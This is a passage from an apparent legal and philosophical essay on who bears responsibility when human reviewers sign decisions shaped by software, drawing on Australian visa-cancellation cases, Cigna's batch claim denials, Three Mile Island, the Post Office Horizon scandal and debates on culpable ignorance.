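On appeal, two of the three judges disagreed. They accepted that some evidence favoured the minister. He knew that the old decision was about to fall, so it made sense to read while he waited, and an entry in the government's document system showed that someone had meant him to do so. Against him were the lawyer's email and the heading of the submission, which asked him to consider it "following" the end of the court case. The judges also relied on a mistake in a statement the minister had signed, which said he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti. Chetcuti had provided none, because the minister had chosen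 a procedure that gave him no notice and no chance to send anything in. Justices Murphy and Rangiah thought that a minister who had read the papers properly would probably have noticed the mistake.

The judges then considered the lack of evidence about when the minister began. Only he and his advisers knew, and they could have told the court. The judges did not decide whether to count the minister's own failure to testify against him, since Australian courts accept that ministers cannot spend their time being cross-examined. But they did count his failure to call McGill against him, because McGill probably knew whether the minister was at his desk. They found it more likely than not that he had started after 10.14, and quashed the cancellation.

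Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought the minister had probably begun reading while he waited. The mistaken statement was formulaic wording that nobody had deleted, and he thought it had no bearing on how long the minister had spent.

The dissent is persuasive about the wording. Someone could read 130 pages carefully and still miss a stock phrase at the top of a form. But if that mistake is set aside, the remaining evidence is close to balanced, and the majority's conclusion depends more on the uncalled witness than the rule in *Jones v Dunkel* strictly permits. The minister's lawyers had warned the court against using silence as a "tiebreaker". Lord Mansfield's maxim gives the majority better support. Chetcuti had produced about as much evidence as a man in detention could, and a short statement from McGill might have answered it.

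The result also depended on two concessions by the minister's lawyers. They accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short, and that he had to read most of the documents himself, the latter apparently because the reasons he signed repeatedly stated that he had. Since the *McQueen* ruling of 2024, which allows a minister to rely on an accurate summary, government lawyers have had less reason to concede the second point.

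### Forty-three minutes for two men

The majority took their standard from the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). Under that standard, a minister who cancels a visa must engage in an "active intellectual process" about the merits of the case. The person challenging the cancellation must prove with clear evidence that the minister did not do so.

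At 4.15 one afternoon in December 2016, a court ordered the immediate release of Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi, whose visas the minister had cancelled over their links to motorcycle gangs. Officials had already planned for fresh cancellations that evening and had warned the minister's office to have a large supply of paper. They emailed two bundles of documents, about 700 pages in all, at 7.37 and 7.43. At 7.49, a member of the minister's staff texted that he "should have it sorted in 40 min". The minister signed the first cancellation at 8.18 and the second at 8.25.

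The judges allowed five minutes for printing each bundle and calculated that the decision-maker had at most 43 minutes to consider both men's cases, or less than four seconds a page. His signed reasons stated that he had given "full consideration to all of the information". The judges accepted that he may have believed this but found that he had not had time to do it. They were more confident in this finding because neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence.

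Reasons are also weaker evidence of consideration when someone else drafted them before the decision. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Burgess v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018), the minister had spent at most 15 minutes on 89 pages, and his reasons again recorded full consideration. But an unnamed official had written them, and the draft was among the papers the minister was supposed to be reading. Justice Charlesworth treated the statements about what he had considered as the drafter's expectation of what he would do, rather than an account by somebody who knew what he had done. The same reasoning applies to any statement that software inserts above a signature, such as "I have reviewed all the evidence".

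### What happened when the minister took longer

The government soon responded to these cases. On the day Chetcuti won his appeal, another minister cancelled his visa for the third time. At 5.13 that afternoon, an official emailed the minister's office to ask how long he had spent on the papers, and the office replied half an hour later that he had spent one hour. There were more than 160 pages, so he had an average of at most about 22 seconds for each.

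The Federal Court of Australia upheld that cancellation in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020). Justice Bromberg held that the time a minister spent on a decision settles the case by itself only if it was too short for even a cursory look. Otherwise a court has to examine the substance of what the minister did. The minister's reasons showed that he understood that Chetcuti had lived in Australia for over 70 years and would suffer if he had to leave. They contained two mistakes that close reading would have caught, but both were minor.

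The same judgment shows that an adverse inference against a decision-maker can make little difference. Less than three hours before the cancellation, Chetcuti's lawyer had sent new material, including a statement of remorse and recent medical records. The government offered no evidence on whether the minister knew of it. Because of that silence, Justice Bromberg inferred more confidently that somebody had at least told the minister about the material. This did not help Chetcuti, because under this procedure the minister had no duty to consider anything Chetcuti sent.

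By 2024 the minister's decision form had a space to record the time taken. Victoria Po'oi, a New Zealander who had lived in Australia since infancy, lost her visa after convictions that included kidnapping. A tribunal restored it, but the minister overrode the tribunal on a Sunday that June. He certified that he had spent 1 hour and 40 minutes on the 414 pages of papers. Her lawyers argued that nobody could properly consider that much material in that time, but they did not argue that the department's summary was inaccurate.

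In *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025), Justice McElwaine of the Federal Court of Australia rejected the challenge. He refused to calculate how long the papers should take to read, because he would have had to guess how fast the minister read and which pages mattered. He also refused to draw an inference from the minister's absence. This time the government had called a liaison officer, and Po'oi's lawyers cross-examined her. She described checking the bundles that weekend and remembered the minister as "meticulous" about attachments.

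Dividing the time by the number of pages puts the five decisions in a neat order.

| Case | Time spent | Pages | Seconds per page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao* (2017) | At most 43 minutes | About 700 | 3.7 | Quashed |
| *Chetcuti* (2019) | At most 11 minutes | About 130 | 5 | Quashed |
| *Burgess* (2018) | At most 15 minutes | 89 | 10 | Quashed |
| *Po'oi* (2025) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 414 | 14.5 | Upheld |
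| *Chetcuti* (2020) | About 1 hour | More than 160 | At most 22.5 | Upheld |

No court has set a threshold between 10 and 14.5 seconds, and judges would probably deny that one exists. The decisions also differ in the evidence about time. In the three that courts overturned, the challenger had to reconstruct the time from emails and court orders, and nobody from the minister's office explained it, whereas the government could cite a figure in the two that courts upheld. Losing cases in which it left the time unexplained seems to have given the government an incentive to provide evidence, since it began to record the time and, in Po'oi's case, produced the kind of witness it had failed to call in Chetcuti's. These changes do not show whether ministers also began to think harder.

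### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law raises a similar question about people who use software to make decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid the article by having a person take part in each decision, so regulators have had to specify how much that person must do.

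In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised its own and European guidance as requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, not routinely apply it, and to have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

Parliament has since written part of this into statute. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) explains that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom on 5 February 2026, without retroactive effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), went out for consultation in March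 and will inform a statutory code. A draft ICO (2026) impact assessment, published in May, found evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The new British law may reduce sham reviews as a side effect, because many organisations no longer need a reviewer to make a decision lawful. It generally allows full automation if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. The law remains stricter about sensitive data, including health information, so it still matters a good deal in a disability claim whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

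The officer had authority to grant the claim, and she had no instruction from any program to refuse it. But if her account was locked and the summary omitted the letter, she could not use that authority on the point that mattered. A department could reply that the software only prepared the papers, as a clerk might, and that the officer made the decision herself. The wording of the test allows both arguments.

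Neither version of the law states directly who must prove that a reviewer's involvement was meaningful. But the GDPR's accountability principle, which the United Kingdom has kept, makes an organisation responsible for following the main data protection rules and for being able to show that it does. Chetcuti had to prove that a minister had not thought about his case, but an organisation that relies on a human reviewer should expect its regulator to ask for evidence that the reviewer did something.

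The leading court decision on such a reviewer is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of April 2023. Drivers for Uber and Ola Cabs had complained that opaque algorithms managed, fined and dismissed them. Uber answered that its staff had reviewed the algorithms' decisions, and the lower court accepted this. But according to Turner (2023), the Court of Appeal found that on the facts these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated.

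The drivers did not have to establish what any particular reviewer had seen or thought. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three drivers' requests for information about the automated decisions, but that a fourth driver's case had not been sufficiently shown. The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified its refusal, and when Uber still did not comply, a court ordered it that October to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

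### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The shortest decision times reported come from American health insurance. In March 2023 the journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, writing for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. It compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that denying fifty claims took ten seconds.

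Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI and was meant to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it, and that patients and doctors could appeal.

This reply is partly reasonable, because checking whether two codes match takes no medical skill and may take only a second. But a doctor's signature suggests that the doctor has judged whether the patient needed the treatment, and nobody can open a medical record in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it. Cigna's defence works only if its doctors had no duty to make that judgement.

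In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients sued Cigna in California. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including claims about health plans under which a medical director was supposed to decide what was medically necessary. At that stage a judge assesses only what the patients allege, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

Some states now impose the duty by law instead of leaving it to the wording of health plans. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.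 These laws make a defence like Cigna's harder to sustain. They do not set a minimum review time, so a patient who suspects that a doctor clicked through a denial without considering it will still need the insurer's records to show it.

### What minutes cannot prove

Although a very short time spent on a document can disprove consideration, a long time cannot prove it, because a person can look at a document for an hour without thinking about it. Justice Bromberg himself wrote that having enough time for the task does not show that a minister performed it. If the benefits officer had the summary open for twenty minutes, she may have been studying it or doing something else.

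The total time spent also does not show which pages a person read. Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, criticises the *Carrascalao* judges for this reason. They found that the minister had not properly considered the two cases as a whole, but they rejected a separate complaint that he had paid only lip service to the material from Carrascalao's solicitors. Donnelly thinks that is illogical, because nobody could know whether the minister had looked at that material. The two findings can both stand if the claimant bears the burden of proof, because forty-three minutes is too short to read 700 pages but long enough to read any particular ten. A claimant whose complaint concerns a single letter, like the man refused a disability benefit, will therefore get little help from the total time.

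Organisations may also let time pass without considering the case. Once they know that a decision made in 11 minutes failed in court and one that took an hour survived, they can leave the papers on a desk or a window open on a screen until enough time has passed. The time on Po'oi's form was the minister's own statement, and the judge relied on it although the minister never gave evidence. Software could make reviewers wait before they can click "approve", but the record would be evidence only that they had waited.

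An organisation has less reason to stage consideration when it saves money by being quick. If Cigna had held each of those claims on a doctor's screen for five minutes, it would have needed about 25,000 hours of doctors' time instead of 100, unless the doctors were doing something else meanwhile. Signing a false certificate is also risky for the signatory. But the time spent is still not good evidence of thought, and courts should prefer evidence that is harder to produce by waiting. The liaison officer in *Po'oi* remembered that one bundle included an audio recording, and that the minister put the case aside until he had a transcript. The minister also queried an attachment that turned out to be wrongly described in the index. Somebody who was only letting time pass would have done neither. However, both incidents concerned other people's cases, so they show how he read that weekend but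 not that he read about Po'oi.

The person whose conduct is in doubt may also not control the evidence. The benefits officer did not decide whether the department would keep a log, and she cannot make it call her supervisor as a witness. It is fair to draw an inference against the department from its failure to produce evidence, but disciplining her for the same failure would punish her for somebody else's choice. *Jones v Dunkel* also does not clearly cover a log that never existed, because the rule concerns evidence that a party could have brought to court. The department can still be criticised for failing to produce evidence it does have.

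On this view, the department should lose if the claimant can point to some sign that the officer never considered his medical evidence, and the department offers only her signature when it could explain what she had in front of her. The department's failure to explain is not a reason to blame the officer, because the department was responsible for giving the explanation.

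## The view that people should not be blamed for what they could not know

Other people had arranged nearly everything about the benefits officer's decision before she saw the case. A manager bought the program, its designers decided what a one-page summary would contain, an administrator set the permissions on her account, and a team leader set how many cases she had to clear each day. If she could not have read the consultant's letter, she is not to blame under the knowledge condition. People who take this view want whoever prevented her from reading it, or the organisation that employs them, to answer for the decision instead.

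People who hold this view argue from both fairness and prevention. It seems wrong to punish someone for failing to use information she did not have, and disciplining an officer for missing a letter she could not open will not help the next officer find one. The people who can unlock accounts, redesign summaries and cut caseloads could prevent the next mistake, but they have little reason to do so if a named officer receives the complaints instead. A department might even keep a reviewer mainly to take the blame, because that costs less than setting up a check that works.

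### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the phrase to people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A *moral crumple zone* protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water supply. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed the operators how much cooling water they had, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium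 core melted.

Newspapers blamed the operators. A presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures", although it also recommended better control rooms. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's designers had decided what the control room would display, and its managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with the pipe.

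Safety rules can make this pattern more likely. Elish notes that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If the pilot then fails to cope, investigators find that only the pilot failed, even if the real problem was the sudden handover.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and both the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine or its manufacturer. Elish suggests that timing mattered, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. She draws on a handful of famous accidents and writes more about public perceptions of blame than about court rulings. These cases show that moral crumple zones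 occur, but not how common they are.

A person in a crumple zone may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system did not warn the safety driver until 0.2 seconds before. Uber's software had also disabled the car's original automatic braking. But the driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking down for about six seconds. Prosecutors charged her and not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, but it is hard to defend charging her alone.

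### Errors that nobody could foresee

Negligence law already protects people from liability for harm they could not have foreseen. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) argues that this protection could leave the victims of AI errors without compensation.

He starts with tools that make recommendations but leave the decision to a person. If a doctor follows such a tool's advice and injures a patient, the patient would normally sue the doctor, whom the law expects to understand her tools. To win, the patient must show that a reasonable doctor would have foreseen the danger and avoided it. But these tools are often useful because they find patterns that no doctor could recognise. A strange recommendation may be a mistake or the kind of insight the hospital bought the tool to get, and the doctor cannot tell which. She therefore could not have foreseen the particular error, even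 with more care, and was not negligent.

Everyone knows, however, that the tool will be wrong in some cases. Selbst worries that errors could stop being anyone's fault and become a statistical certainty, so that the people they injure regularly lose in court, even if the tool reduces the total number of injuries. Courts usually adapt to a new technology as they learn what careful use of it looks like. Selbst doubts that they will adapt to AI without help, because companies keep their systems secret, the technology changes quickly, and careful use differs from one setting to another. He concludes that legislation may have to require systems that people can interpret, or that victims will need some other route to compensation.

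This argument is strongest for tools whose output nobody can check. It is weaker for the benefits officer, whose program only summarized a file. Anyone can foresee that a summary will sometimes leave out something important, and anyone with the file and enough time can find the omission. If the officer could not, it was because she lacked access to the file or had too much work, and her department controlled both.

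In reply to arguments like Selbst's, Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts should consider whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. When American juries decide whether someone was negligent, most courts already do not require the precise injury to have been predictable. In an example Abungu takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Similarly, a developer whose AI agent controls household appliances can foresee that it might injure someone, even if nobody could have predicted that it would turn on a stove one night and start a fire. Abungu adds that developers should not benefit from their systems' obscurity, since they chose to give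 up some interpretability in return for performance.

The reply applies only to developers whose agents work with little or no supervision and cause personal injury. A claim could still fail on *proximate cause*, where courts ask whether the harm was closely enough connected to the careless act and pay more attention to the specific injury and chain of events.

This view settles less when applied to a human reviewer. The officer could foresee that relying on a summary might lead her to refuse a valid claim. But she was careless only if she also had a reasonable way to prevent that, and with a locked account she may have had none. Her department could foresee the same kind of harm and could have unlocked the account.

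In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft, Rane similarly argues that nobody should expect users to predict an AI system's mistakes, whereas its creators could predict many of them with enough testing but currently have little incentive to look. Rane cites a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the jury was not persuaded by Tesla's argument that the driver should have intervened. However, the jury's August 2025 verdict put two thirds of the fault on the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, and one third on Tesla. Dividing the fault seems right, because the driver could have watched the road and Tesla could have designed a safer system.

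### Giving the reviewer reasons

Moving blame from reviewers to developers is difficult to justify, because the developers may not have been able to know either. Baum and colleagues think that developers will often not be morally to blame. Many people contribute to a system, perhaps none of them could have foreseen a particular bad output, and the system may have been the best that anyone could build.

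Baum and colleagues nevertheless want someone to be properly open to blame. The prospect of blame encourages people to be careful, and April, the applicant whom a biased hiring program ranked low, has a grievance that the victim of a natural disaster does not. They would therefore keep a human in the loop and ensure that this person meets the knowledge condition. For Herbert, the personnel manager who rejected April, that means knowing the reasons for the program's ranking.

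Suppose Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the program does not. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the program or overrules it. Comparing their track records might help if one were clearly better, but past hiring decisions are difficult to score. Without reasons for the program's ranking, Baum and colleagues argue, the program is pointless when it agrees with him and undermines his responsibility when it disagrees. If he learns that it relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he can at least ask whether these are standing in for her race.

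The argument is persuasive about disagreements, as long as the explanation is true. Baum and colleagues require the explanation to identify the information that actually produced the recommendation. That requirement is hard to meet. Rane cites research in which language models gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Herbert also needs the time and knowledge to use the explanation. Without them, it could leave him worse off, because the company can say it warned him.

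An explanation of the program's summary would not have helped the benefits officer much either. It could have listed the documents the program used, but the consultant's letter would not have been among them. She needed the letter, or at least a list of everything in the file.

### Whoever chooses the evidence

Chiodo and colleagues formally describe how far a person's judgement can affect an outcome. They use the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot work out. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their version the source is a human, and a question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results. They concentrate on three roles for the human.

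- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real questions. The person can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, the program does its work and then asks one real question, and the person's answer is the result.
- In *involved interaction*, the program and the person pass the work back and forth, with no fixed limit on the number of real questions.

A route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the whole journey with the driver step by step.

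An officer who sees only a program's summary of a claimant's file has an endpoint role, meaning that she judges the summary and never the file itself. If two files differ only in that one contains a consultant's letter, and the program produces the same summary for both, she has no basis for deciding them differently, however careful she is. She can recover what the program removed only if she has a working link to the file and time to use it.

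Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the program is doing, so that one large black box becomes several smaller ones. But after many exchanges, in which each answer shapes the next question, it may be impossible to tell which exchange led to the mistake, even with a record of them all, whereas a person's contribution is easy to see when she gives a single answer at the end. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining how a system reached its result and attributing responsibility for it.

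The trade-off is real, but the clarity of an endpoint role is less useful than it seems, because it shows who gave the final answer but not whether she could have given a better one. Assigning responsibility on that basis alone creates moral crumple zones.

European data protection law has begun to examine the steps that come before a final decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the case as one in which the human's role at the end of the process had in practice shrunk to trivial monitoring.

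Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, uses the example of a prosecutor to show why it matters which information a decision-maker is given. A police officer tells her that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder and that the accused owns the type of gun the killer used, but does not mention a video that supports the accused's alibi. She charges the man, and he turns out to be innocent. Although she signed the papers, the mistake happened mainly because of what the officer left out.

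Davidovic writes about military targeting, in which armed forces combine drone footage, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture. She argues that agents built on language models would do this by deciding which sources to trust, what to look for next and when to consult a human. A commander who then approved a strike would be reasoning about evidence the agent had selected. In her view, human judgement must help explain why one target was hit rather than another, and this kind of final approval does not. She acknowledges that no public evidence shows such an agent at the core of Lattice, a battle-management system made by Anduril, but she expects armed forces to use these agents increasingly.

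She is right that selection matters this much, but that does not mean a decision based on selected evidence is never a real one. Judges decide on selected evidence every day. In court, however, two opposing sides select the evidence, and each can point out what the other has omitted. A commander with one fused picture or a benefits officer with one summary has no such help.

### The Post Office and Horizon

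The most serious British example of people being held responsible for what they could not find out involved Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI, which the Post Office began to install in its branches in 1999. *Sub-postmasters*, self-employed people who ran most of the branches under contract, entered their transactions and counted their cash, and Horizon calculated how much there should have been. If the count fell short, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. In many cases no money was missing, and errors in the software had caused the apparent shortfall.

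Sub-postmasters had to sign off their accounts regularly to keep trading, and Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. They could pay a shortfall at once, or have the debt moved to a central account and phone a helpline. Some who could not pay declared cash they did not have so that the accounts would balance, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900. Many sub-postmasters went to prison.

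Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline about 90 times over shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 a High Court judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He could not, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the data that might have helped him. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

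Two 2019 judgments by Mr Justice Fraser changed this. Both were in *Bates v Post Office*, a High Court claim by about 550 sub-postmasters. In the March judgment, on their contracts, Fraser held that signing the accounts did not turn a disputed shortfall into a debt. The Post Office had to investigate fairly before demanding money, and had to prove that the loss was genuine and that the sub-postmaster's carelessness or error had caused it. The Post Office then asked Fraser to stand down. He refused, and Sir Peter Coulson refused the Post Office an appeal. *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur* (Rose, 2026) reports that Coulson's decision later drew an allegation of impropriety.

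In the December judgment, which concerned the software, Fraser found that the original version of Horizon, used in branches until about 2010, was "not remotely robust". Bugs had caused false shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Expert witnesses from both sides agreed that a sub-postmaster would find some causes of a shortfall difficult or impossible to identify from the reports available in the branch.

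That finding is about available information, and the benefits officer's case has no such finding. The sub-postmasters took about twenty years to obtain theirs, because the organisation accusing them controlled most of the evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Other cases are still under review. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported criticism of the department's slow progress in re-examining those prosecutions.

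A rule of evidence had made the defendants' position worse. In the 1980s and 1990s, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in a 1999 Act, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present rule to that Act. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. According to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof shifts to the party relying on it. To show this, a sub-postmaster usually needed records of Horizon's faults, which Fujitsu held.

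The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption from January to April 2025. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. After the Horizon inquiry published the first volume of its final report that July, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as existing law and called for urgent reform.

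### Making the organisation answer

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that lawmakers should first specify the human's role. It identifies nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons, slowing a process down and bearing the liability. The support a person needs depends on the role. Someone who is supposed to correct errors needs the evidence, time to examine it and authority to disagree, but almost none of this support is necessary for someone who is there only to bear the liability. A benefits department that had to declare that its officers were there to correct errors would struggle to justify denying them access to the medical evidence.

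Ben Green doubts that defining the role will be enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded, partly from experiments on automation bias, that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Before an agency deploys an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm for that kind of decision and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. A benefits department could gather that evidence by giving officers some summaries that omit a crucial letter and counting how many officers notice.

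Neither proposal compensates anyone whom a bad decision has already harmed. A tribunal can often correct a wrongly refused benefit by ordering payment, but an injured patient needs damages. The usual way of making an employer pay damages depends on an employee having committed a wrong, and an employee who could not have known about the danger may have committed none. In that case, the patient needs a claim against the organisation itself, either for arranging the work carelessly or under a rule that makes it pay even without fault.

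Chiodo and colleagues find a possible model in English asbestos litigation. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled on the cases of workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose fibres caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months Parliament made each employer liable for the full amount, which protected victims whose other employers had gone out of business. A comparable rule could make a hospital and its software supplier pay for an injury without anyone having to prove what a doctor had understood.

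Green's proposal would help reviewers the most, because it could stop an organisation from relying on a check that does not work. Liability would help victims more, and would still apply when a system failed after passing its test.

### Buying an excuse

Selbst himself worries about excusing users too easily. He writes that if liability moved to manufacturers whenever a tool was involved, professionals could disclaim their duties "by buying a fancier computer". They would have an even better excuse if the computer was hard to understand.

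Supporters of this view can answer that ignorance excuses people only for what they could not have known. A surgeon may be unable to see why a program recommends an operation, but she can know whether anyone has tested it on patients like hers and whether she has skipped the usual examination. If she deliberately avoids asking, she is wilfully blind and has no excuse. This answer is convincing for a surgeon who chose the program, but it gives less reason to hold a benefits officer responsible if her department installed the program and told her to use it.

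Some philosophers object that there is no responsibility gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that society can decide how reliable a military robot must be, as it does for a bridge. If the robot falls below that standard, the people who built or deployed it are responsible. If it meets a fair standard and still fails, nobody is to blame, but nobody did anything wrong either. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that Matthias's idea of a gap relies on too narrow a notion of responsibility. Even where blame does not fit, people can still demand that those who built or used a system explain themselves and do better. Baum and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that an explanation is not enough for someone like April, who ought to be able to direct her anger at a person who deserves it.

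The sceptics are probably right about most decisions that a human signs. At Three Mile Island and at the Post Office, someone other than the person who took the blame knew about the problem or could have found out. A real gap in responsibility is possible in the officer's case but unlikely, because everyone who shaped her work would have to have been careful. The sceptics' view is therefore another reason to look beyond the person who signed.

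The missing log is a harder problem for this view, because nobody can tell whether the officer qualifies for the excuse. Fraser's ruling on the sub-postmasters' contracts suggests a way to handle this doubt. He placed the burden of proof on the organisation that ran the system and wanted the money. A department that wants to discipline an officer is in much the same position.

The department should not blame the benefits officer for missing the consultant's letter unless it can show that she could have seen it. The people who chose the program, set her permissions and decided her caseload should answer for the refusal, and the department should pay to put it right.

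## The view that failing to find out is itself the fault

On this view, ignorance excuses a person only if she is not to blame for being ignorant. Supporters agree that nobody deserves blame for what they could not have known. But they point out that ignorance often results from a decision not to open a file, test a program or ask what a summary leaves out, and the fault may lie in that decision. If ignorance always excused people, the safest course for a decision-maker would be to avoid finding out.

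The argument applies to the benefits officer's managers as well as to her. If she had the link and a few spare minutes, not clicking it was her choice. The managers may not have known that the program dropped medical letters, but they had months to test it, far more time than she had.

### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who, trying to help a premature baby, gives it too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the danger because he has not read a recent medical journal that explains it. His fault lies in the earlier failure to read, which Smith calls the *benighting act* because it left him in the dark. *Culpable ignorance* is ignorance that results from such a fault, and *tracing* means following blame back from a harmful act to the earlier choice that produced it.

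Tracing does not settle how much blame the doctor deserves. A colleague who also skipped the journal was equally neglectful but never treated such a baby, and so harmed nobody. Some philosophers blame the two equally for the neglect and attribute the difference in outcome to luck. An officer who never opened original documents would have taken the same risk on hundreds of files, most of which happened to contain nothing that mattered.

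A more serious objection is that the earlier choice may itself have been innocent. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen argues that if the doctor did not realise he ought to be reading the journal, that ignorance must also be his fault for him to be blameworthy, and so must any ignorance that led to it. He is therefore to blame only if, at some earlier moment, he knew what he ought to do and did something else. Such moments are hard to identify, even in one's own life, so Rosen concludes that people can rarely be confident that anyone deserves blame for an act done in ignorance.

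Manuel Vargas adds, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), that the person may have been unable to foresee the consequences of the earlier choice. In his example, a teenager makes himself callous to become popular, and as a middle-aged manager he lays people off cruelly without noticing his cruelty. At 15 he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs.

William FitzPatrick replied to Rosen in 2008 that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to correct it, given her abilities and opportunities, but failed to do so through faults such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. She can be culpable even if she never knew she was doing wrong. This view is closer to how people ordinarily judge one another. It also suits a case with few records much better, because an investigator can often reconstruct a person's opportunities from rotas, training schedules and access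 settings, whereas Rosen's test requires evidence of a private moment of bad faith.

Vargas's objection is also much weaker when an organisation made the earlier choice, because a department buying a summarising program can foresee that some summaries will leave things out.

### What courts expect people to find out

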